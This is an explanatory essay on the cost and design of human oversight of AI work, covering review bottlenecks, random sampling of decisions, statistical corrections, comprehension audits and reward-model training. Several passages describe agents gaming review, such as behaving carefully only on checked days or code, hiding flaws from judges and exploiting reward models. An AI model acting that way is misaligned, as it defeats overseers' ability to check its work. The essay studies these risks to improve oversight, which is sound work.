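On average, the experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5, a model from 2025, was 90 times as fast, so it took about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work to a human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working without the model. With the older GPT-4o, whose work won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than without a model.

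Most of the remaining time in this example goes to redoing bad work, which better models would reduce. But if the model's work were always good enough and the expert still reviewed all of it, the total would be about 114 minutes, a 3.6-fold speedup. Making the model faster would hardly improve on that. The calculation understates the model's advantage because it leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work. It also ignores the damage from catastrophic mistakes, so skipping the review looks safer than it is.

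Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described the same effect in its own software. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, and that in the second quarter of that year a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and not quality, so the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller, but there is still more code to review. If checking one engineer's daily code took a colleague an hour in 2024, checking eight times as much to the same depth would take a full working day.

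Anthropic says that "human code review has become a new bottleneck". It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the unimproved parts of a process limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a change used to take four hours to write and one to review. If writing becomes eight times faster, the total falls from five hours to one and a half, and review takes two-thirds of that time. Even if writing took no time, the process would be only five times as fast.

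In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work. Reviewing each fix for an hour would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, far less than four years. But if one engineer had to finish the reviews within the month, or 160 working hours, they would have only about 12 minutes per fix.

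Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it goes into the main code. The company tested this tool on its past record and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and missed the rest. The company's engineers had missed the bugs it would have caught, so the tool is a useful addition that takes very little human effort.

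*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that AI writes at least 75% of the company's new code. OpenAI has also published figures on how often its coding agents succeed and how often people have to intervene, but these don't measure whether the staff understand the code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues conclude, much as Shlegeris does, that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

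### Would a few thousand labels be enough?

Some researchers doubt that cost matters much. The online post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes this as roughly the default view in the field. On this view, a few thousand samples of human feedback seem to be about enough in practice, and if they weren't, developers could, at the extreme, pay everyone to provide more. The author disagrees and expects that all available human labour would be too little to align AI systems robustly, but gives no calculation.

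The default view has some support. About 20,000 quick labels were enough to prevent every catastrophe in Pong. In DeepMind's early experiment with school maths problems, labels on the individual steps of only 1,560 solutions trained a reward model that cut wrong answers by more than a third. A model already trained on a lot of text may need only a few examples to learn what its developers want.

A few thousand labels help much less with rare faults. If one code change in 2,000 contains a particular security hole, 3,000 random reviews will include one or two examples on average. The chance that they include none is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%, and in that case even perfect reviewers would miss the fault. The number of labels needed also depends on how varied the faults are. Road Runner had many more ways to die than Pong, and about the same number of labels left a gap that the agent found. Training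 creates more gaps because it changes what the agent does, which makes some of the original labels out of date.

Approval before an action is different because every risky action needs its own verdict, however well the model has learned from earlier ones. Even if every reviewer were paid, the number of people available would limit this kind of review. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 developers and their AI agents were saving about 275 million code changes a week on GitHub. Reviewing each change for an hour would take almost 7 million people working full time and, at 100 dollars an hour, would cost 27.5 billion dollars a week. That is more than twice the estimated spending on AI training data for all of 2025. Nobody would propose this much review, since many of the changes are tiny and people wrote some of them.

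If a few thousand labels are enough, careful evaluation is easier to afford. A developer with $10 million who needs only 3,000 labels can spend about $3,300 on each, which pays for 33 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

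## Reviewing only a sample of decisions

A developer who can afford 3,000 careful reviews has to choose which decisions to review. The simplest method is to pick them at random. Christiano calls one version of this counterfactual oversight. Its main advantage is that an AI system cannot behave better just on the decisions that will be checked.

### Decide first, draw afterwards

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano considers how to supervise a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment. He suggests that the machine consult a person with a very small probability, such as 0.001%, and otherwise do what it predicts the person would have told it to do. This would replace having a person give every order, or watch and step in when necessary. At a rate of 0.001%, an agent that makes 10 million code changes would trigger about 100 reviews. If each review took an hour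 and cost $100, the total would be $10,000.

The reviewer can spend hours on a decision the system made in seconds, because the review can finish long after the system has acted. Christiano imagines one person who is responsible for a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully reviews a few decisions a day.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the random draw should come after the decision. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The examples go out of date, and they may contain accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. If every change to the company's payment code in the training examples happened to be safe, an agent could learn that any change to that code is safe. If reviewers keep sampling at random from the agent's real work, unsafe payment changes will appear in the sample about as often as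 they occur in that work.

As long as the agent cannot predict which decisions will be selected for review, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions come from the same distribution. An agent that deletes a permission check in 5% of all its changes will do so in about 5% of the reviewed ones. So if its reviewed work is good on average, its unreviewed work from the same period is too. Christiano considers this more protection than most systems need, and doubts that researchers would ever need cryptographically secure random numbers to select the sample.

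Reviewers can easily bias the sample by accident, though. If they skip very large changes because an hour is not enough to review them, their verdicts apply only to the smaller ones. If they review only what the agent does on weekdays, an agent that can read the date could learn to be careful only on those days.

The guarantee covers averages over many decisions, not any single decision. A harmful action has usually taken effect by the time the reviewer sees it, and most harmful actions never reach a reviewer. The accuracy of the verdicts also depends on the reviewer's judgment.

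The agent may also predict the reviewer badly. Christiano says that a system with a weak understanding of people could make errors that a person on the spot would have caught. The better a system understands people, the fewer reviews it needs to learn from. He also accepts that, even with random review, a system trying to exclude people altogether would have many opportunities to do so.

### How many reviews it takes to see a failure

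Suppose a share *p* of an agent's decisions are failures and a reviewer always recognises one. The chance that *n* randomly chosen reviews find no failure is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is close to 3/*p*.

| Failure rate | Reviews needed | Working years at one hour each | Cost |
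|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.15 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 | $300,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1,500 | $300 million |

Real reviewers miss some faults. If an hour's review finds this kind of fault 71% of the time, as in the earlier example of a reviewer searching for the missing permission check, the number of reviews needed in the first row rises from 299 to about 420.

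The same rule limits what a developer can conclude from a sample with no failures. A developer who reviews 3,000 random changes and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the agent makes 10 million changes, up to about 10,000 of them could still be faulty.

Random sampling works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If 20% of changes have a defect, 400 reviews will find about 80 of them and measure the rate to within about four percentage points. That costs 40,000 dollars, whether the agent makes ten thousand changes or ten million. But if one change in a million causes a disaster, the same 400 reviews have only a 0.04% chance of including one, and the developer should expect ten disasters over 10 million changes.

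*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about language models in general, arguing that events almost impossible to observe during testing will happen often enough to matter once the public uses a model. Researchers have looked for more efficient ways to estimate such risks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each test query a continuous risk score and extrapolates from a small test to the much larger number of queries in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses a model at intervals as it writes and shifts computing power to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare failure. Both approaches suit failures that a program can recognise, but they would be much harder to use for a fault that takes a person an hour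 to find.

### Correcting cheap scores with careful ones

A developer usually has cheap scores for all of an agent's decisions as well as careful verdicts on a few. The cheap scores alone may be consistently wrong, and the careful verdicts alone may be too few for a precise estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them. Their method takes the average cheap score over a large set and corrects it by the average error the judge makes on the carefully reviewed set:

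*estimate = (average of f over N unreviewed decisions) − (average of f − Y over n reviewed decisions)*

Here *f* is the cheap score and *Y* is the careful verdict. The variance of the estimate, which determines how far it tends to stray from the truth, is

*Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N*

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. With careful verdicts alone, the variance would be *Var(Y)/n*. When *N* is very large the second term nearly vanishes, so the method helps if the judge's errors vary less than the verdicts themselves do.

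Suppose a cheap judge scores 10,000 code changes and marks 13% of them as faulty. Reviewers examine another 400, chosen at random, and find that 80 of them, or 20%, are faulty. The judge misses 36 of those 80 and wrongly marks 4 good changes as faulty, so 10% of its verdicts on the 400 are wrong. In total it marks 48 of the 400 as faulty, or 12%, which is 8 percentage points too low. Adding those 8 points to the original 13% gives a corrected estimate of 21%.

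| Method | Estimated fault rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge alone | 13% | ± 0.7 points |
| 400 careful reviews alone | 20% | ± 3.9 points |
| Both combined | 21% | ± 3.1 points |

The cheap judge's narrow interval is misleading because it reflects only chance variation, not the faults the judge tends to miss. It would take about 650 careful reviews alone to get an interval as narrow as the combined one, so using the judge saves 250 hours of reviewing, or $25,000.

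With a very poor judge, this formula could give a wider interval than the reviews alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight estimated from the data. If the scores are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the careful reviews. The resulting interval is essentially never wider than one based on the reviews alone.

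The correction is valid only if the reviewed decisions come from the same distribution as the rest, which an unpredictable random draw ensures. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If the developer trains the judge on the same 400 verdicts, the judge will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

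Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six sets of translations that people had already scored in full. They hid most of the human scores, estimated how much better one translation system was than another, and compared the result with the full data. When they used one automatic judge alone, intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time. When they combined that judge with a small number of human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

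Gao and colleagues also show that the share of human labels a judge saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its scores and people's. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the labels, and 0.3 saves 9%. In the code example the squared correlation is 0.44, so the best weight would save a little over 40% of the careful reviews.

They also recommend giving both systems the same inputs when comparing them, because using different inputs almost always increased the variance and in one dataset nearly tripled it. With few human scores, the standard statistical test can produce too many false positives, so they offer an alternative that is more reliable for small samples.

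Other recent work applies similar corrections to chatbots and safety tests. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses about 55,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with the people only 68.34% of the time, so the method first predicts which comparisons the model is likely to judge as people do. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. It measures a judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set and adjusts the test to allow for them.

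These savings are limited when the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction of this kind can then reduce the number of careful labels by more than half, and the savings in their experiments were even smaller. A developer testing its best model may have no better model to use as a judge, so it should probably expect to save some of the careful reviews but not most of them.

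The method also does not solve the problem of rare disasters. If the judge misses a one-in-a-million fault and none of the 400 reviewed changes contains it, the method makes no correction for that fault. It estimates only the overall fault rate, so the developer knows that about 2,100 of the 10,000 changes are faulty but not which ones.

### Choosing what to review

The example had reviewers examine about 4% as many changes as the judge scored. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best rate for a fixed budget. If every decision has the same chance of careful review, that chance should be

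*√( (c_g / c_h) × E / (V − E) )*

where *c_g* and *c_h* are the costs of a cheap and a careful verdict, *E* is the judge's average squared error and *V* is the variance of the careful verdicts. Suppose a cheap score costs 10 cents and a careful review costs 100 dollars. With *E* = 0.10 and *V* = 0.16, as in the example, the best rate is √(0.001 × 0.10/0.06), or about 4%. If the judge is too inaccurate, the best policy is to give every decision in the evaluation a careful review and ignore the judge.

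Reviewing some decisions more often than others can be better still. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of review should rise with the square root of the judge's expected squared error, until the error is large enough that every decision gets a careful review. If that error is 0.16 for complicated changes and 0.01 for simple ones, reviewers should look at the complicated changes four times as often.

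A sample chosen this way makes the agent look worse than it is, unless the developer corrects for the selection. Suppose the judge rates 1,000 of 10,000 changes as doubtful, and 20% of those are faulty. Of the other 9,000, 1% are faulty, so the true overall fault rate is 2.9%. If reviewers find 80 faulty changes among 400 doubtful ones and 1 among 100 of the others, the fault rate in the sample is 16.2%.

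To correct this, the developer divides each result by the change's probability of being reviewed. Each reviewed doubtful change then counts as 2.5 changes, and each of the other reviewed changes counts as 90. The estimated number of faults is 80 × 2.5 + 1 × 90 = 290, or 2.9% of the total. But the estimate now depends heavily on the one fault found among the 100 confident cases. It would have been 2.0% if the reviewers had found none there, and 3.8% if they had found two.

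This correction works only if every decision has some chance of review. A developer who reviews only the cases the judge is unsure about will never find its confident mistakes, and no weighting can correct for them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on comparisons of answers from two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. To estimate GPT-4's win rate to within a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget required without the cheap judge. The expensive verdicts came from another language model, not from people. On a question-answering task with human verdicts, choosing uncertain cases for human review was only slightly better than choosing cases at random. The judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were far from perfect, and simulations that used its true errors in place of those estimates often did much better.

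Developers can also choose which decisions to review based on what is at stake. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to payment code contains a fault that would cost a million dollars. If a review finds such a fault 71% of the time, it prevents an expected loss of 710 dollars, well above the review's cost of 100 dollars. If one in ten changes to the wording of a help page contains an error that costs 100 dollars, a review prevents an expected loss of about 7 dollars and is not worth doing. This is a good way to prevent damage, but someone has to decide in advance which changes are dangerous, and a change that speeds up an export function may not look like a security change. An agent that trains on these verdicts may also learn to be careful only in the parts of the code that reviewers check.

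The agent could decide when to ask for help. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person has chosen to oversee. If the AI does not ask, its action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention would be impractical or too expensive.

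Overman and Bayati prove that under certain conditions, whenever the AI benefits from acting more independently, the person is no worse off. The conditions include a penalty to the AI for asking and a particular match between the two sides' incentives, which the designer has to build in. In a simple grid world, an AI learned to ask when it came near lava, and the simulated person learned to oversee it there. The AI reached its goal safely even though the simulated person knew only which moves avoided the lava and picked among those at random. They also trained two language models to play the two roles in tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and safety violations fell.

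The verdicts collected this way are mostly about decisions the agent was unsure of, so they contain little information about its confident mistakes. The office robot that mistakes a cellphone for rubbish has no reason to ask before throwing it away. Penalising the agent too heavily for each question makes this worse. A developer can check for these mistakes by also reviewing a random sample of the decisions the agent made without asking.

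### Examining the people responsible for AI work

Random checks can also test whether the people in charge of an AI's work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do much of their AI research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it, in a meeting like a doctoral oral exam.

The unit of review is a contribution, which is a meaningful piece of work such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. It may contain many pull requests. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. For up to about ninety minutes, the team has to explain how the work was designed, what the code does, how it can fail and why they made their choices. They may use AI tools to find and display things but not to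 produce answers. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field generally knows.

In an invented example, a team's system tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team lead tells an auditor that the system leaves out any test run that stops early. The auditor asks to see the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The lead does not know whether that has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every pull request.

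Auditors can choose contributions because they look risky, but Bodkin and colleagues want some of the choices to be random so that trends are meaningful. They calculate how many random audits would be needed for a good chance of finding at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
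| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are small because the audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. The numbers hold only if failures are independent. Auditors would have to rely on warning signs to find a single badly understood component among thousands.

A failed audit would stop the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including use inside the company, until the team could show that it understood the work. A lesser gap would result in a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, or a single failure that affected a critical system, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. The penalties fall on the organisation, and a failure should not count against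 anyone in a performance review. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully.

To see whether human attention is declining, one study compared merged pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. The pull requests came from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use, and the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024.

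| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume alone, so some may not use AI. The comment rates cover only changes that a person reviewed. For ordinary accounts, the fall in comments is much larger than chance could explain. The 95% intervals are 1.74 to 1.90 for changes without detected AI use and 1.32 to 1.57 for changes with it.

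The fall in comments per line is less dramatic than it looks, because the changes have become longer. In the study's monthly figures, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. The rest of the decline comes from the extra lines, some of which a program may have generated. Still, reviewers are commenting less on each change, even though longer changes may need more scrutiny.

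The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes is also uncertain, because the difference disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. Among projects that had been active throughout, the review rate for the high-volume accounts in June 2026 was 44% rather than 20%.

These review rates are far above the 16% in the study of AI agents' pull requests described earlier. That study covered changes that agents submitted themselves, including ones that projects never merged. Most of the AI-assisted work here presumably came from people who used an AI tool and submitted the result under their own names. As in that study, the records don't show how closely anyone read a change. Work inside AI companies may also differ from their public projects.

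No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors carry out 22 audits. If one in ten contributions would fail, that many audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. If it found few gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were poor at detecting ignorance. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may also hesitate to fail it, and competition could push companies to weaken the rules.

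A team can pass an audit even if its work is wrong. In another of the paper's invented examples, an engineer reruns a test that gave a strange result, reports the second run and cannot justify discarding the first. The team passes because the engineer can explain what happened and recognises the weakness when questioned. Such an audit can therefore show that somebody is able to judge the AI's work, but it does not replace judging that work.

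## Training a cheaper judge from a few careful verdicts

Carefully reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen attempts can show how often a coding agent makes mistakes, but training needs a score for every attempt. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 code changes during training and the developer can afford to review only 5,000. Researchers call this kind of problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent observes its reward on only some episodes (complete attempts at a task), but the developer wants it to do well on all of them.

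The developer could train on the 5,000 reviewed changes and ignore the other 95,000, but the agent would learn slowly. Learning which quick checks predict the careful verdict, and when, helps. A cleaning robot might learn that a user's quick answer to "Is the room clean?" usually matches what hours of inspection would reveal, and that a lack of visible dirt usually predicts the quick answer. But if the robot hides the mess under the rug, a lack of visible dirt no longer predicts what a careful inspection would find. A robot that trains for the careful verdict gains nothing from hiding the mess, provided that some of the careful inspections cover rooms where it has tried this.

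*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an early formal version of this problem, in which the reward is known in some settings and the agent must also succeed in others where it is not. A common solution is to train a reward model on the decisions people have judged and use it to score the rest. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) tested this on robot-arm tasks. Policies that only imitated recorded behaviour scored between a third and two-thirds as well as policies trained on the true reward. Learned reward models greatly narrowed that gap using the same human annotations.

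### Learning from comparisons

Suppose a reviewer has examined two versions of the export function. Version A keeps the permission check and version B deletes it, and the reviewer prefers A. A reward model gives each version a score, *r_A* and *r_B*, and the standard formula turns these into a predicted probability that the reviewer prefers A:

*P(A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))*

Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which for this comparison is

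*loss = −ln P(A)*

Suppose the model at first scores A at 1 and B at 2 because B's code is shorter. It then gives A a 27% chance of winning, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores swap, A's predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The more confidently wrong the model is about a comparison, the more that comparison changes it.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 11 and 12 would give the same prediction as 1 and 2. One comparison also can't show why the reviewer preferred A, so the model might learn to mark down changes that delete permission checks, or it might learn to favour longer code. It needs other comparisons to separate the two, such as one between a long change that deletes the check and a short one that keeps it.

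*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method could work with modern neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one with the better behaviour. Meanwhile, the reward model learned from their choices and the agent trained on its scores. With 700 comparisons, agents in simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and results with 5,500 comparisons varied from game to game. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

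People saw less than 1% of what the agents did, but a typical comparison took them only three to five seconds. The labels were therefore cheap, and most of the saving came from needing few of them. If each of the 900 backflip comparisons had taken an hour, together they would have cost 90,000 dollars at the running example's price.

### How training exploits the judge

A reward model is an imperfect judge, so training a policy against it can lead to over-optimisation. The policy usually improves at first, because better work tends to score higher, but it can get worse once it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

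Measuring this over-optimisation precisely would take many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised language models against these smaller models and tracked how the large model scored their outputs.

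One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the judge picks its favourite. The true score followed the formula

*R = d × (α − β × d)*

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* is *ln n − (n − 1)/n*. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the judge. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. The true score peaks at 1.0 when the judge chooses among about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 when it chooses among about 22,000. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully with 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, but the true score again rose and then fell.

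Larger judges and judges with more labels held up better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. A developer paying for one-hour reviews would have spent $200,000 to reach that threshold. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, while training one judge four times on the same labels brought no improvement. These judges were models from 2022 that had to learn to give scores from scratch, whereas a current language model can grade many kinds of work without training on any labels.

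Random errors alone would not usually make the true score fall. Suppose a judge's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Picking answers the judge scores higher then raises the true score by one point for every two points of the judge's score. The true score rises more slowly than the judge's, but it never falls. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore suggests other errors, such as a consistent blind spot like the dirt sensor's failure to detect dirt under the rug.

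Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far the number of labels limits what optimisation can achieve. Their result is roughly

*gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence. If *K* is smaller, the developer is stopping too early to use everything in the labels. If *K* is larger, the extra optimisation can only exploit the judge's mistakes. Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the possible gain by only about 29%. The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people.

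The mathematics assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare before learning anything about their quality. So it does not rule out larger gains from collecting labels in rounds, with each round covering what the agent has most recently learned to do.

### Why the labels have to be fresh

Old labels seldom cover an agent's latest tricks, but reviewers can correct the judge by labelling the work that exploits it.

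When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons for Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The agent loses most points early in training, so the early clips may have taught the reward model little about how to win one. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

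In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how many labels this can save. Their offline method used only labels on answers from the original model. Another method retrained the judge and the policy after every 25,600 labels, and their online methods updated both after every 64. The best method was online and also chose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the offline method's result with 200,000. They project that a million labels collected this way would be worth a billion offline ones, but that extrapolates far beyond their data.

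A reward model trained on human choices supplied these labels instantly. Twenty thousand labels make about 312 batches of 64. If human reviewers took an hour per label, the reviews would take nearly eight working weeks, even with 64 reviewers working at once. Larger batches would reduce the wait, but each label would then apply to a slightly older version of the agent.

### Training on stories and research plans

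*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this approach on work that takes judgement to evaluate. It used a stronger AI model in place of a human expert, which made it affordable to compare the cheaper methods with training on expert verdicts alone.

In one task, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. The expert, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a detailed critique of each story and then scored it from 0 to 100. In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment that one researcher could complete in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert for these plans. In both tasks, the cheap judge was a copy of the model that did the writing, so it was about as capable as the writer and weaker than the expert.

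Ye and Benton first trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 verdicts. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measured every other method by the share of the gain it recovered. For example, a method that recovered 80% of the gain on stories raised their average score by about 31 points.

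Ye and Benton then trained each writer on scores from the cheap judge, which used the same grading instructions as the expert. The expert checked the writer's progress every 50 to 100 training steps, and they kept the last version before its score fell. This recovered 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for plans. They also tried using the expert's feedback to improve the writer's instructions without changing its parameters. That recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

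### Improving the judge by prompting

The next method changed the judge's instructions but not its parameters. Each round of the story task began with new stories and the expert's critiques of them. The expert model used ten of these critiques to write a rubric, or detailed grading instructions, for the weaker judge. Ye and Benton repeated this 20 times and kept the three rubrics that produced the closest agreement between the judge and the expert on another 800 stories.

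The writer then trained on the judge's scores, and after every 50 steps the expert graded 100 new stories. Training continued until the average grade fell noticeably, then paused while the expert supplied fresh critiques for new rubrics. Catching the fall early was important because over-optimisation was difficult to reverse.

After four rounds, prompting had recovered up to 35% of the possible gain for stories, using about 3,000 expert verdicts, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. Ye and Benton used most of those verdicts to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Nearly all the improvement came before the second update. On research plans, prompting also recovered about 35%, no better than the 39% from the judge's original instructions.

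Giving the judge a few complete examples of the expert's grading worked less well than giving it a rubric. Such a judge could agree closely with the expert at first, but the writer soon learned to exploit it. Choosing examples separately for each story topic recovered about 35% but took around 5,000 verdicts, and the same method did not improve results on research plans.

### Improving the judge by fine-tuning

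Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, then updated it at regular intervals with feedback on the writer's latest work. For stories, the smallest version started with 3,000 verdicts and added 1,500 every 500 training steps. The largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps.

| Method | Stories: gain recovered | Research plans: gain recovered |
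|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the writer's instructions | 0% | 25% |
| Improving the judge by prompting | up to 35%, with 1/50 of the verdicts | about 35%, with 1/30 of the verdicts |
| Fine-tuning the judge on fewer verdicts | about 80%, with as few as 1/20 of the verdicts | 100%, with 1/10 of the verdicts |
| Fine-tuning the judge on more verdicts | 100%, with 1/3 of the verdicts | 100% |

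At an hour per critique, using a tenth as many verdicts would cut the running example's cost from $10 million to $1 million, and using a twentieth would cut it to $500,000. Many developers still couldn't afford either amount. The method also needs a large first batch of verdicts. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story judge on only a few, its agreement with the expert got worse before it improved.

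Another experiment shows the value of fresh labels. Ye and Benton used the story judge from each round to train a new writer from scratch. The judges from the second and third rounds produced the full gain, but the judge from the first round did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained writer's stories, but the later judges did better on stories from a writer that had already trained for several hundred steps, because they had learned from such stories.

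Agreement with the expert was a useful guide to how well a judge would work, but measuring it reliably took about 1,000 expert verdicts. In some later rounds of prompting, the writer's work got worse even though the judge's scores still agreed somewhat with the expert's, perhaps partly because quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long.

The ceiling in these results is somewhat uncertain. Direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the writer's output lose its variety, so Ye and Benton had to decide by hand where to stop and what to count as 100%. They ran each method only once or twice. The expert model that provided the feedback also scored the results, so the figures measure how well the writers met that model's standards. Human experts would probably be less consistent and could disagree about what makes a good story.

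### Why critiques worked better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many verdicts as in the largest fine-tuning experiment. After every update, the writer began to exploit this judge within 200 steps. A judge given only the written critiques did as well as one given both critiques and scores.

A critique contains much more information than a score. Suppose a reviewer gives the faster export function 30 out of 100. The number alone doesn't show whether the problem was the deleted permission check, the length of the code or a missing test. A critique identifies the deleted check, so the model can learn to look for the same problem in other changes. Scores are also noisy. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by four or five points.

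The judge trained on critiques also learned to write an assessment before giving a score, while the other gave only a score, so some of the advantage may come from this extra reasoning. A developer can benefit from both the critiques and the reasoning, and a reviewer who has spent an hour investigating a change needs only a few more minutes to write down what they found.

### Choosing which decisions to label

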